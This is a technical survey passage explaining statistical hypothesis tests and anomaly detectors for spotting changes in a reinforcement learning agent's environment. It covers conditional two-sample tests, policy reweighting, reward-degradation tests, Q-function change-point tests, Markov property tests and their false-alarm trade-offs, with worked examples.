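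One observation can also have several explanations. *GalilAI* (Sontakke, Iota et al., 2021) describes a robot that fails to lift a block. The block may be heavy, a case the robot met in training, or it may be light and seem heavy because an actuator is broken. Wibowo and colleagues leave to future work the general problem of recovering the cause from the data.

### Holding the policy fixed

The simplest remedy is to compare data collected under the same policy. If the policy is fixed, a real difference in the states visited must come from something else, such as the initial states, the sensors or the dynamics. The rate of random exploration and the way the policy runs on the hardware must also stay the same. Wibowo and colleagues count rounding a network's outputs as a change to the policy's implementation, since it can alter which action the agent takes.

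An operator who updates an agent every week could run an old, frozen version for a few episodes each week as a reference. Those episodes may earn less reward, and in some settings the old policy may be unsafe.

Holding the policy fixed prevents the false alarm in the two-state example, but it doesn't prevent the missed change, because the policy was already the same before and after that change. It also can't reveal a change in something the agent never tries. If a warehouse robot never enters the cold store, ice on the floor there won't affect its data.

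### Comparing next states

A more direct approach is a conditional two-sample test, which compares the next state only between steps with the same state and action. Zhu and Zhao (2026), in *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions*, explain that an ordinary test on the combined data may reject solely because the conditioning variables have different distributions. Here those variables are the state and action, and the policy affects both.

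*General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2024) uses an equivalent formulation. If knowing which sample a step came from does not help predict the next state once the state and action are known, the dynamics are the same wherever the samples can be compared.

Both samples must cover the same pairs of state and action. The two policies in the example have no pair in common, because the A-seeking agent never moves out of A on purpose and the B-seeking agent never stays there on purpose. If each agent instead takes the other action 10% of the time, 1,000 steps give roughly these counts:

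| State and action | A-seeking policy | B-seeking policy |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 738 | 18 |
| A, move | 82 | 162 |
| B, stay | 18 | 738 |
| B, move | 162 | 82 |

Suppose the B-seeking data come from the changed environment, and the change happens to leave these counts the same. The fall in the success rate of "move" from 0.9 to 0.45 is easy to detect with 82 attempts in one sample and 162 in the other. The rise for "stay" from 0.9 to 0.95 is hard to detect, because in state A it means about one failure in 18 attempts instead of two.

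If the tester assumes that "stay" works equally well in both states, they can pool the states and compare 756 attempts on each side, which is enough to detect the rise. But if only the floor in A has become slippery, pooling could hide the change or make it seem to affect both states.

With continuous states, some such assumption is unavoidable. Lee and colleagues prove that if the conditioning variables are continuous, a test that limits false alarms to $\alpha$ for every possible distribution has power of at most $\alpha$ against any change. Intuitively, two robots almost never occupy exactly the same position, so if their next positions differ, the reason may be a change in the dynamics or the slight difference in where they started. Ruling out the second explanation requires an assumption like smoothness, under which nearby positions have similar consequences.

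Available methods make this assumption in different ways:

- *Distance and Kernel-Based Measures for Global and Local Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Testing* (2022) gives more weight to comparisons between steps with similar conditioning values. Zhu and Zhao note that bias becomes harder to control in this approach as the number of conditioning variables grows.
- Lee and colleagues estimate how much more common each state and action is in one sample than in the other. They then reweight the steps and apply a kernel or classifier test. In the table, each of the B-seeking agent's 18 attempts to stay in A would count 41 times, so the result would depend heavily on a few steps.
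- Zhu and Zhao train one model to predict which sample a step came from and another to learn the distribution of outcomes. They test whether the errors of the two models are still related after accounting for the conditioning variables.

The theory behind the last two methods assumes independent observations within each sample, so applying them to every step of a trajectory would need further justification. Zhu and Zhao's limit on false alarms also holds only in large samples and if both models become accurate fast enough as the sample size grows.

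### Reweighting to a common policy

A tester who knows how likely each policy was to choose each action does not need to estimate those probabilities. *Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts* (Thams, Saengkyongam and colleagues, 2021) resamples data from one policy so that the sample looks like data from another, then runs an ordinary test.

They apply this to a contextual bandit, a simple kind of reinforcement learning in which each round is separate. The agent sees a context $z$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward. If policy $q$ produced the data and $p$ is the policy of interest, each round gets the weight

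$$r(z,a) = \frac{p(a\mid z)}{q(a\mid z)}.$$

An action that $p$ would take twice as often as the policy that collected the data gets twice the weight. The method draws $m$ different rounds out of $n$, favouring those with large weights. It preserves the ordinary test's false alarm rate and power in large samples if the average squared weight is finite and $m$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$. Thams and colleagues prove that this limit on $m$ is necessary in general, although larger resamples often work in practice. They suggest increasing $m$ until the resampled actions no longer match policy $p$.

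In one experiment, an agent chose among four actions at random for 30,000 rounds. About 173 rounds ($\sqrt n$) were then resampled to test whether another policy would have produced different rewards. An MMD test and the Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks, both detected differences in the average reward, and Mann-Whitney had more power. When the other policy changed only the spread of rewards, MMD detected the difference and Mann-Whitney did not.

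This experiment compared two policies in one environment. To detect a change in the environment, the tester would resample the old data to match the new policy and compare the result with the new data. The distribution of contexts would also have to stay the same, or the test could detect a change in the contexts instead.

A resample of 173 out of 30,000 rounds wastes most of the data. Thams and colleagues show that if no weight exceeds a known limit $M$, the tester can keep each round with probability $r/M$, where $r$ is the round's weight, and obtain an exact i.i.d. sample from the other policy. With four equally likely actions, the weights never exceed 4, so this would keep about 7,500 rounds.

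Longer episodes are much harder to reweight because earlier actions affect later states. Correcting only the current action's probability leaves the distribution of states uncorrected, so an episode's weight has to be the product of the ratios at every step. In the two-state example with 10% exploration, each ratio is either 9 or 1/9, and its average square is 8.1. Over ten steps, the average squared weight is $8.1^{10}$, or about 1.2 billion. As a rule of thumb, dividing the number of episodes by this figure gives the equivalent number of unweighted episodes. Resampling both records to a policy that picks each action half the time lowers the figure to about 27,000, which is still far too high for most records.

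### Reordering a record when the agent's algorithm is known

*Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data* (Nair and Janson, 2023) adapts the permutation test to data from an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns. The method guarantees that the false-alarm rate stays within a chosen limit at any sample size, but the tester must know the algorithm that chose the actions.

Consider a series of rounds with context $c_t$, action $a_t$ and outcome $y_t$, where the contexts are i.i.d. and $h_{t-1}$ is everything that happened before round $t$. The probability of the whole record is

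$$\prod_t P(c_t)\;P_{\text{alg}}(a_t\mid c_t,h_{t-1})\;P(y_t\mid c_t,a_t).$$

The null hypothesis is that the last factor does not change over time. Under this hypothesis, reordering the rounds does not change the product of the first and last factors, whose values are unknown. It changes only the middle factor, the probability that the algorithm would have chosen those actions in that order, which the tester can calculate. Each random reordering therefore gets a weight proportional to this probability. The p-value is the total weight of the orders with a statistic at least as large as the observed one, including the observed order itself.

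Suppose an agent repeatedly presses one of two buttons. It chooses its first button at random. After a win it presses the same button again with probability 0.9, and after a loss it switches with probability 0.9. It loses on button 1, then wins twice on button 2. We want to know whether the environment improved.

| Order of rounds | Probability of the actions | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on 1, win on 2, win on 2 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405 | 0.82 |
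| Win on 2, loss on 1, win on 2 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045 | 0.09 |
| Win on 2, win on 2, loss on 1 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045 | 0.09 |

An ordinary permutation test would treat the three orders as equally likely, so a statistic that is largest when the loss comes first would give a p-value of 1/3. The weighted p-value is 0.82, because we should expect a loss at the start from an agent that abandons losing buttons.

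Nair and Janson can also hold the contexts and outcomes fixed and re-randomise only the actions. This tests whether the actions have any effect on the outcomes in a given context. An operator could use it to check whether a robot still responds to its steering commands, if the policy chooses those commands partly at random.

Reordering single steps works less well when each action affects the next state. A valid order must start in the same state as the original, and each step must begin in the state where the previous one ended. In the two-state world, the path A, A, B, A can become A, B, A, A, and a long record has many such alternatives. Nair and Janson point out that there are few alternatives unless the number of states is small. If a robot's sensor readings never repeat exactly, the original order is the only valid one, so the p-value is always 1.

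The tester can instead treat each episode as a single round and reorder whole episodes. This allows for an agent that learns between episodes, but it may take a lot of computation, because finding the probability of the actions under a new order requires knowing what the agent would have learned from that order. For a large neural network, that could mean repeating the training for every reordering. The test's weights on the different orders may also concentrate on the original one, which leaves the test with little power.

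### Choosing actions that expose a change

All these methods depend on what the agent happened to try. Sontakke and colleagues instead let the agent experiment. They compare this to a pilot who feels the aircraft drifting and sways it from side to side to find out whether the cause is a crosswind or a failed engine.

Their agent, GalilAI, trains in environments that differ in known ways, such as the mass of a block, while other properties stay constant. In a new environment, it proceeds as follows:

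1. It finds the training environments that most resemble the new one. If it cannot lift a block, these will be the ones with heavy blocks.
2. It searches for a sequence of actions whose results divide all these environments, old and new, into two clearly separate groups.
3. If the new environment ends up in a group of its own, the agent concludes that a property that was constant in training has changed.

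This requires a useful internal description of each training environment and the ability to try new actions in both the old environments and the new one. It also relies on the properties acting independently. All of this is much easier in a simulator. On a real aircraft with a failed engine, trying new actions may be dangerous.

In simulations of a three-fingered robot, GalilAI raised no false alarms in ten runs per setting and always detected a change in the sensors' frame rate, but it often missed small changes in other properties. With simulated walking robots, it was poor at detecting a 20% change in body mass for two of the three bodies, and it had limited success detecting changes in gravity when the new value was close to normal. Some of its experiments make physical sense, such as letting itself fall to measure gravity and using its body as a sail to detect wind.

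GalilAI does not calculate a p-value or set a limit on false alarms, but an operator could combine deliberate actions with an ordinary test. In the two-state world, an agent that seeks A tries "move" only about ten times in 100 steps. If it chose "move" at every step, it would make 100 attempts, of which about 90 would succeed before the change and 45 after it.

### An agent that is still learning

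As an agent learns, it changes its behavior and therefore the data it collects. If it starts by acting at random in the two-state world, it spends half its time in A. Once it has learned to seek A, it spends 90% of its time there. A test comparing data from its first and last weeks will detect the shift caused by learning, whether or not the environment has changed.

Wibowo and colleagues do not count this as a distributional shift, because they hold the policy's learned parameters fixed when comparing the two situations. For the same reason, they also exclude the difference between a fixed dataset and the states visited by a policy trained on it. An alarm can still be useful in these cases, because the agent's estimates of which actions are best come from earlier data and may be unreliable in states those data barely cover.

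Learning can also hide a real change. In the grid-world experiment, PPO was still improving when the researchers moved its field of view by one cell in each direction. Its average success rate rose from 73% in the 50 episodes before the change to 76% in the 150 after it. Only a comparison with runs without the change showed that it would otherwise have done better. Monitoring for a fall in average success would have missed the change.

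Operators can make later comparisons easier by saving each version of the policy and recording the probability of every action it takes. Without those probabilities, they would have to estimate the weights that Thams and colleagues use. Tests of constant dynamics or values, such as the one by Li and colleagues, do not treat a change in the states visited as a change in the environment, but they also need data on the relevant actions. Agents usually explore less as they learn, so data on the actions they have come to avoid become scarcer.

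## Hypothesis tests designed for reinforcement learning

Researchers have designed several tests for data from reinforcement learning agents. The tests differ mainly in what their null hypothesis assumes is constant: a fixed agent's rewards, the values of the best actions, or the transitions between states. A single change can alter one of these without altering the others, so two valid tests can produce different results on the same data.

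### A fall in a fixed agent's rewards

Greenberg and Mannor treat the rewards in an episode of $T$ steps as a list $X_1,\dots,X_T$. They assume that episodes are i.i.d. but put almost no restriction on the rewards within an episode, which may be correlated and may have averages and variances that differ from step to step. The policy must stay fixed, and the tester needs reference episodes from a time when the agent was working well. The tester uses these to estimate the average reward at each step and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which contains the variance of each step's reward and the covariance between the rewards at every pair of steps.

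Measurements in HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, show why a whole matrix is useful. Greenberg and Mannor recorded 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps from one fixed agent. Correlations between rewards lasted for hundreds of steps and depended on where in the episode the two steps were, as well as on the time between them. The variance also changed throughout the episode. The earlier example of a series with a single $\rho$ could not describe such data.

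The null hypothesis is that new episodes have the same average rewards and the same covariances as the reference episodes. The simplest alternative is uniform degradation, in which the average reward falls by the same unknown amount at every step and the covariances do not change. The test statistic is a weighted sum of the rewards,

$$s = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t X_t, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1},$$

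where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. If the rewards are independent, each weight is one divided by that step's variance, so noisy steps count for less. The test reports a deterioration when $s$ falls below a threshold.

If the rewards are jointly normal, no other test with the same false alarm rate has more power against uniform degradation. The proof uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result that the best way to choose between two distributions is to use the ratio of the probabilities they give the data. Here that ratio increases with $s$ whatever the size of the drop, so the tester does not have to guess the size in advance.

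Real rewards are often far from normal. For these, Greenberg and Mannor prove a weaker result, that with many episodes the weighted sum has at least as much power as the plain average. Suppose there are $K$ episodes and every average reward falls by $\epsilon/\sqrt K$. (The drop has to shrink as $K$ grows, or both tests would eventually have a power of 1.) At level 0.05, the two powers approach

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon T}{\sqrt{\mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma\,\mathbf{1}}} - 1.645\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\!\left(\epsilon\sqrt{\mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}} - 1.645\right),$$

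the first for the plain average and the second for the weighted sum.

If an episode has two steps with independent rewards, whose variances are 1 and 9, the weights are 1 and 1/9. With 100 episodes, $\epsilon = 2$ means a drop of 0.2 in each reward. For the plain average, $\mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma\,\mathbf{1}$ is the total variance, 10, and the power is $\Phi(4/\sqrt{10} - 1.645) \approx 0.35$. For the weighted sum, $\mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}$ is $1 + 1/9$, and the power is $\Phi(2.11 - 1.645) \approx 0.68$. The plain average would need about 2.8 times as many episodes to reach the same power.

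Most of this gain comes from giving the noisy reward less weight, so that it doesn't obscure the less noisy one. A test that ignored the second reward would have a power of 0.64, much higher than a test on the plain average of both. If every reward had the same variance and every pair the same correlation, the weights would be equal and there would be no gain.

### Deterioration in part of an episode

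A change may affect only some steps. If the first reward in the example rises by 0.5 and the second falls by 3, the total falls by 2.5, but the weighted sum rises by $0.5 - 3/9 \approx 0.17$. The test would then be less likely to raise an alarm than if the rewards had not changed.

Greenberg and Mannor also derive a test for partial degradation, in which rewards fall by the same amount in an unknown fraction $p$ of the steps. Computing the exact likelihood ratio would require a search over every possible set of affected steps. Their approximation subtracts each step's usual average from its reward and multiplies the differences by $\Sigma^{-1}$, the inverse of the rewards' covariance matrix. It then totals the results for each step across all episodes and sums only the lowest fraction $p$ of these totals. For small drops and normally distributed rewards, the test's power is close to the best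 possible. In their experiments they set $p$ to 0.9, so the test ignored the highest tenth of the totals.

### A bootstrap for continuous use

For a single test, the tester repeatedly samples whole episodes at random from the reference set, computes the statistic for each sample, and takes the 5th percentile as the threshold. The method does not assume normality and also works for a record that ends partway through an episode.

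Continuous monitoring brings back the problem of repeated tests. Greenberg and Mannor test several times per episode, each time looking back over both a short and a long stretch of recent data. A short window detects a large fall quickly, and a long one can pick up a small fall. They set a common threshold for all these tests with a bootstrap they call BFAR:

1. Draw reference episodes at random, with replacement, and join them into a record as long as the planned monitoring period plus the longest window.
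2. Run every planned test on this record and note the smallest p-value.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Choose the threshold so that only 5% of the smallest p-values fall below it.

In HalfCheetah, running 40 tests per episode for each of two windows over 50 episodes makes 4,000 tests. A Bonferroni correction would set the p-value threshold for each test at 0.0000125. The bootstrap can be less strict because it accounts for the fact that tests on overlapping data tend to give similar results. In practice, the p-values are computed from a limited number of random draws. With too few draws, the threshold can equal the smallest possible p-value, so no alarm can ever sound.

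The false alarm limit applies to a monitoring period of fixed length, unlike the limit in testing by betting. If the limit is 5% over 50 episodes, monitoring an agent for 500 episodes carries roughly a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

### Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Humanoid

Greenberg and Mannor tried the tests on three simulated tasks: balancing a pole (Pendulum), running (HalfCheetah) and walking without falling (Humanoid). They trained an agent for each task, froze it, recorded reference episodes and then changed the environment. For each change, they monitored 100 separate runs.

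| | Pendulum | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode | 200 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Reference episodes | 3,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Episodes monitored per run | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Look-back windows, in episodes | 3 and 30 | 5 and 50 | 3 and 30 |
| Tests per episode | 20 | 40 | 10 |

When nothing changed, the false alarm rates were close to the intended 5% per run. The new tests detected an increase in the penalty for effort in every run of all three tasks, usually within a few episodes. They also always detected random noise in Pendulum's actions. Three standard tests did very poorly on these changes: the plain average, CUSUM, and Hotelling's test, which checks for a change in the averages in any direction. In Pendulum, the plain average detected nothing even when the penalty tripled.

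HalfCheetah's rewards are noisiest late in the episode, so for some changes the three standard tests did better with the first 100 steps of one episode than with ten complete episodes. The window needed depended on how far rewards fell. The short window was enough to detect a 30% increase in the effort penalty quickly, but detecting a 10% increase required the long one.

Pendulum also showed a weakness of the weighting. The variance of its rewards differs between steps by up to five orders of magnitude, so a few steps with low variance dominate the weighted sum. When the researchers lengthened the pole, some rewards fell but the heavily weighted ones rose slightly, and neither weighted test performed well. When they shortened it, the tests raised an alarm because the heavily weighted rewards had fallen, sometimes even when the average reward had risen. Such an alarm can be a useful early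 warning of a change, but it does not show that the agent is earning less reward. The researchers got reasonable results for every change they tried by running the plain average, Hotelling's test and the partial-degradation test together, with one BFAR threshold for all three.

Ten thousand reference episodes would be hard to collect on a physical robot. In HalfCheetah, 300 were enough to control false alarms, and 100 gave similar power against two of the changes. Fewer episodes were needed because Greenberg and Mannor first averaged the rewards over blocks of 25 steps. This reduced each episode from 1,000 steps to 40 blocks, and the number of distinct entries to estimate in the covariance matrix from about half a million to 820.

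The test needs rewards to keep arriving after deployment, and it cannot detect a change that leaves the average rewards the same. In the two-state world of the previous section, halving the success rate of "move" left the average return at 90 but raised the standard deviation from 3 to 5.2. The test would raise an alarm in about 17% of single episodes instead of 5%, but only because low totals had become more common. More episodes would not help, since the test detects changes in the average, which has stayed the same.

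### A change in the value of the best actions

Li and colleagues test a property of the environment, so the policy that collected the data may change over time. The property is the optimal action-value function, $Q(s,a)$. This is the expected sum of future rewards for an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and chooses the best actions from then on. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes distant rewards count for less, with a reward $k$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^k$. The function satisfies the Bellman equation,

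$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \,\middle|\, s,a\right],$$

where $R$ is the reward for this step and $s'$ is the next state. The best action in any state is the one with the highest value.

The null hypothesis is that this function stays the same throughout a period. The function at each moment is the one that would apply if the current rewards and transition dynamics lasted forever.

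The two-state world shows what such a test can add. Suppose the agent earns a point for every step in A and $\gamma = 0.9$. When "stay" becomes more reliable and "move" less so, the optimal values change as follows:

| State and action | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 9.10 | 9.18 |
| A, move | 8.38 | 8.53 |
| B, move | 8.10 | 7.36 |
| B, stay | 7.38 | 6.71 |

Being in B has become clearly worse, even though the average reward is the same. With enough data, a test on these values can detect the change.

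In the table, the best action is still to stay in A and to move when in B, so the agent has no reason to change its policy. Li and colleagues want to know whether the optimal policy has changed, and they test the values because the values determine it. If the values are constant, so is the optimal policy, but the values can also change without changing the policy. For example, doubling every reward would double every value and leave the best actions the same.

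### Estimating and comparing the values

With many possible states, nobody can estimate a separate value for each. Li and colleagues describe each state by a list of random Fourier features and write $Q$ as a weighted sum of them, with separate weights for each action. They find the weights by fitted Q-iteration:

1. Start with a guess for $Q$.
2. For every recorded step, compute the target $R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ from the current guess.
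3. Fit new weights by ordinary least squares, so that the weighted sum predicts these targets as well as possible.
4. Repeat with the new $Q$ until it settles.

To look for a change at time $u$, they do this twice, once with the data before $u$ and once with the data after it. Since nobody knows $u$, they try every candidate except those in the first and last 10% of the stretch, where one side would have too little data. If $v$ is the fraction of the stretch before $u$, the test statistic is

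$$\max_u \;\sqrt{v(1-v)}\;\times\;\text{average of } \left|\hat Q_{\text{before}}(s,a) - \hat Q_{\text{after}}(s,a)\right|,$$

where the average is over the states and actions in the record. The square root is 0.5 for a split in the middle and 0.3 for one at either end of the search, so lopsided splits count for less. Two other versions of the test use the largest difference over all states and actions instead of the average. One of them first divides each difference by its standard error, which stops a poorly estimated value from dominating.

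The threshold comes from a multiplier bootstrap, which relies on the errors in the Bellman equation,

$$\delta = R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

Under the null hypothesis, these errors average zero regardless of what happened earlier, so errors at different steps are uncorrelated even if the states are strongly correlated. The bootstrap multiplies each estimated error by an independent standard normal number and computes the resulting differences between "before" and "after". The p-value is the share of 2,000 such simulations that give a larger statistic than the real data. The wild bootstrap described earlier needed slowly changing multipliers, whose correlation length was hard to choose. Independent multipliers are enough here if the state contains everything from the past that matters for the future.

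To find the latest change, Li and colleagues test a short stretch that ends at the present, then longer and longer ones. When a stretch first gives a significant result, they treat the previous one as the latest period without a change. An agent can then learn from this period alone. They test each stretch at level 0.05, so the chance of at least one false alarm over the whole search can exceed 5%.

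### False alarms and power in simulation

In one set of simulations, Li and colleagues generated 25 or 100 trajectories of 100 steps, with a change around step 50 in either the rewards or the transitions, and repeated each setting 100 times. All three versions of the test kept the false alarm rate near 5% on stretches without a change. Power increased with the number of trajectories and the amount of data from before the change. Gradual changes were harder to detect than sudden ones. The two versions based on the largest difference had slightly more power than the one based on the average with 25 trajectories, but all three had similar power with 100. The two versions based on the largest difference also take longer to compute.

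In a second simulation, with 100 subjects, 50 steps and a change at step 25, the test raised too many false alarms on the stretch that began exactly at the change. The states just after a change are still far from their new long-run distribution, and this effect took about five steps to fade. The search therefore usually placed the change at step 30 instead of 25. This is a small error for learning a new policy, because it loses only five steps of usable data.

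Li and colleagues also let the agents keep learning while further changes occurred, on average every 50 steps. When the actions had strong effects, agents that learned only from data since the latest detected change earned much more reward than agents that used all the data, and about as much as agents that were told when the changes happened.

### The Intern Health Study

The Intern Health Study followed trainee doctors for 26 weeks. Each week, an app sent them suggestions to be more active with probability 1/4. Li and colleagues described each doctor's state by step count, sleep, mood and the previous week's step count, and used the average daily step count as the reward. They ran the test and learned a policy on the first 22 weeks, then used the last four to estimate how many steps a day the policy would produce.

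| Specialty | Doctors | Changes found | Policy from data since the latest change | Policy from all 22 weeks | Random prompts, as in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 141 | At least one | 8,296 | 8,128 | 7,777 |
| Pediatrics | 211 | At least two | 7,849 | 7,960 | 7,721 |
| Family practice | 125 | None | 7,984 | 7,984 | 7,957 |

These figures are for $\gamma = 0.95$. Discarding the older data gained about 170 steps a day in emergency medicine but lost about 110 in pediatrics. The loss may have occurred because the system changed and later changed back, which would explain why the p-values fell and then rose again as the stretch grew longer. The oldest data would then resemble the newest and still be useful for learning. A significant test shows that something changed within the stretch, but not that all the data before the change is out of date.

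The differences are 2% or less and come from four weeks of data, so they are modest evidence that the test improves policies. The theory also assumes that one action is clearly better than the rest in every state. This assumption may not hold for phone prompts, which could make almost no difference to many doctors.

The test works best when the data contain plenty of every relevant action, as a randomized study ensures. It cannot detect a change in the spread of the rewards around the same average, or a change in the transitions between equally valuable states. The operator also cannot determine from a significant result whether the rewards or the transitions changed. Li and colleagues leave direct tests of the rewards and transitions to future work.

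### A change in the transitions

Chen, Tang and Gupta (2022), in *Change Detection of Markov Kernels with Unknown Pre and Post Change Kernel*, monitor the transitions of a Markov chain as they happen. An agent with a fixed policy produces such a chain. A Markov kernel gives the probabilities of the next state given the present one, and is unrelated to the kernels that measure similarity.

Their method compares pairs of consecutive states, $(X_t, X_{t+1})$, because comparing only the share of time spent in each state can miss a change, as it does in the two-state world. There, the share of pairs in which the agent is in B both times rises from 1% to 5.5%.

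The null hypothesis is that the pairs keep the distribution they had in a reference record. At each step, the method computes the MMD between the reference pairs and the latest $r$ pairs, then subtracts a constant slightly larger than the MMD expected by chance. The result is negative on average if nothing has changed and positive after a large enough change. The method adds up these results much as CUSUM does and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold $b$.

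Chen and colleagues prove that the average time to a false alarm grows at least exponentially with $b$, while the delay in detecting a change grows at most in proportion to $b$. A higher threshold is therefore cheap in theory. For large thresholds, the bound on the average delay is roughly

$$\frac{b+\alpha}{D-\epsilon},$$

where $\alpha$ depends on how quickly the chain forgets its past, $\epsilon$ is a small safety margin, and $D$ is the true MMD between old and new pairs minus twice the possible estimation error. This guarantee says nothing about small changes. Even if the pairs were independent and the reference record unlimited, a window of 100 pairs would have an estimation error of up to 0.1, so $D$ would be negative for any MMD below 0.2.

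The proofs require uniform ergodicity, which means that the influence of the chain's starting state fades at a guaranteed rate, whatever that state is. The constants in the bounds are rarely known, and Chen and colleagues set theirs by adjusting the subtracted amount until the result stayed negative on data without a change. They demonstrate the method on a simulated four-dimensional series in which each state depends on the previous one. The running total began to climb soon after they doubled the noise variance, and also after they shifted the noise's average by 0.05. These demonstrations do not measure how often false alarms occur or how long detection takes on average.

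Unlike the two previous tests, this one needs no rewards, so it cannot detect a change in the rewards alone. It also misses changes in states the agent never visits, and a policy update could trigger it.

### Does the state contain enough of the past?

Both Li and colleagues and Chen and colleagues rely on the Markov property, which means that once the current state and action are known, earlier ones do not help predict what happens next. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) develops a test whose null hypothesis is that this property holds.

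They illustrate a violation with the tiger problem, a standard puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. The agent can listen, but the noise it hears comes from the tiger's door only 70% of the time. Suppose the latest noise came from the left. The next will also come from the left with probability 0.64 if the one before the latest did too, but with probability 0.50 if that one came from the right, because the two cancel out. The latest noise alone is therefore not a complete state.

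The test fits two models with random forests, a method that averages many decision trees. A forward model predicts a function $f$ of the next state from the present state and action, and a backward model predicts a function $g$ of the previous state and action, also from the present ones. The test then averages the product of their errors,

$$\bigl[f(S_{t+1}) - \hat f(S_t,A_t)\bigr]\,\bigl[g(S_{t-1},A_{t-1}) - \hat g(S_t,A_t)\bigr].$$

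If the Markov property holds, the surprising part of the next state is unrelated to the surprising part of the previous one, so the average is close to zero. The functions $f$ and $g$ are waves with random frequencies, and the test uses the largest result across 100 pairs of these functions and several time gaps.

Using two models makes the test less sensitive to mistakes in either. Under the null hypothesis, the expected product is zero if either model is correct. If both are slightly wrong, their errors multiply, so two errors of 0.1 produce a bias of only about 0.01. The models also make predictions on trajectories not used to fit them.

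Shi and colleagues applied the test to eight weeks of hourly data from six people with type 1 diabetes. The state contained blood glucose, carbohydrates and exercise, and the action was the insulin dose. The test rejected the Markov property when the state covered one, two or three hours, but not when it covered four (p = 0.068). They then learned dosing policies from states of different lengths and scored them with a penalty for glucose outside the normal range. The estimated score was −90.8 with one hour of history, −52.6 with four and −59.6 with ten, so four hours was also the best choice for learning.

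In simulations modelled on these data, the false alarm rate was close to the chosen level in almost all cases. But in a 2025 review, Shi cites later simulations in which the test sometimes raised too many false alarms. He considers a 2023 version, which replaces the random forests with generative models, more reliable. That version also selected four hours, with a higher p-value of 0.24.

Shi and colleagues test the Markov property by assuming that transition probabilities stay the same over time, so a significant result could mean that the Markov property fails or that the probabilities changed. If they changed halfway through a record, earlier steps would help reveal which half the present step belongs to, and the past would seem to matter for the future. Li and colleagues assume the Markov property in order to test for changes over time. An operator who doubts both assumptions therefore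 cannot resolve the doubt by running one test after the other.

The test also requires a fixed policy that chooses actions from the present state alone. It can lack power. In the tiger problem, a state made from any fixed number of past noises is incomplete, but with 50 trajectories the test often failed to reject the Markov property.

### Edit distances between trajectories

Lee and Shim (2025), in *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures*, treat the states an agent visits as letters in a word. They compare each episode with the path the agent would follow if every action had its intended effect. One of their measures is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one word into another. If the agent slips in a maze and passes through two squares off the intended path, but still reaches the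 goal in the same number of moves, the distance is 2 although the reward is the same.

Lee and Shim use Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal variances, to test the null hypothesis that the average distance is the same in old and new episodes. The method needs a fixed policy, states that can be treated as symbols, and an intended path for comparison. It does not use rewards or a model of the environment.

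They tried it in a maze of 25 squares, where each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and sideways otherwise. To simulate a change, they added random noise to the transition probabilities.

| Noise level | Average Levenshtein distance | p-value against no noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.65 | – |
| 0.1 | 2.75 | 0.0003 |
| 0.2 | 2.19 | $7\times10^{-63}$ |
| 0.3 | 3.05 | $8\times10^{-51}$ |
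| 0.4 | 2.73 | 0.002 |

Every difference is significant, but the distance does not increase steadily with the noise. At a noise level of 0.2, the agent stayed closer to the intended path than before, although Lee and Shim expected more noise to push it further away. Random changes to the probabilities can by chance make the right moves more reliable. The distance therefore cannot measure how much the environment has changed, and a change that leaves the average distance the same would go unnoticed.

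The p-values are also too small because the t-test treats overlapping measurements as independent. Each setting had 1,000 episodes, but the method computes a separate distance from each square on the intended path onwards, so one episode contributes several measurements. With only 1,000 independent values on each side, the difference between 2.65 and 2.75 would not be significant at the 0.05 level. Lee and Shim found no significant differences between two sets of episodes from the unchanged maze, but a single comparison for each measure cannot establish a false alarm rate of 5%.

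A permutation test on whole episodes, with one distance for each, would avoid the overlapping measurements.

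## Anomaly detectors for reinforcement learning agents

A test that treats each episode as one data point has to wait for the episode to end, which may be too late for a robot whose motor is failing. Much of the work on monitoring agents therefore uses anomaly detectors, which score how unusual each time step or short window of steps is and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The operator usually sets the threshold from normal runs, for example at the value that 95% of their scores stay below.

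### Alarms per step and per episode

A two-sample test at level 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm for a whole sample. The 95% threshold produces false alarms on 5% of all normal steps, so a normal episode of 500 steps contains 25 on average. Neighbouring scores are correlated, so these alarms tend to cluster and some episodes may have none. The rate per step therefore does not determine how many episodes contain at least one false alarm.

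To limit the chance of a false alarm per episode, an operator can record the highest score in each of $n$ normal episodes and set the threshold at the largest. If the episodes are exchangeable, the chance of a false alarm in a new one is at most $1/(n+1)$, as in a permutation test on a single input. A 5% limit therefore takes 19 normal episodes, and a 1% limit takes 99.

Most papers on these detectors report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a high value does not guarantee few false alarms. For example, if normal scores follow a standard normal distribution and a fault raises their mean by 2.33, the AUROC is 0.95. A threshold at the 95th percentile of normal scores then catches 75% of the faulty steps, but it also raises an average of 25 false alarms per episode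 of 500 normal steps. A threshold that allows one false alarm in 10,000 normal steps catches only 8% of the faulty steps. That may be enough to detect a lasting fault, but a brief one would probably go unnoticed.

In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) tested detectors on sensor faults in Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Their best detector had an AUROC of 1.00 but still raised alarms at 11% of normal steps. They considered false alarm rates of around 10% far too high for practical use.

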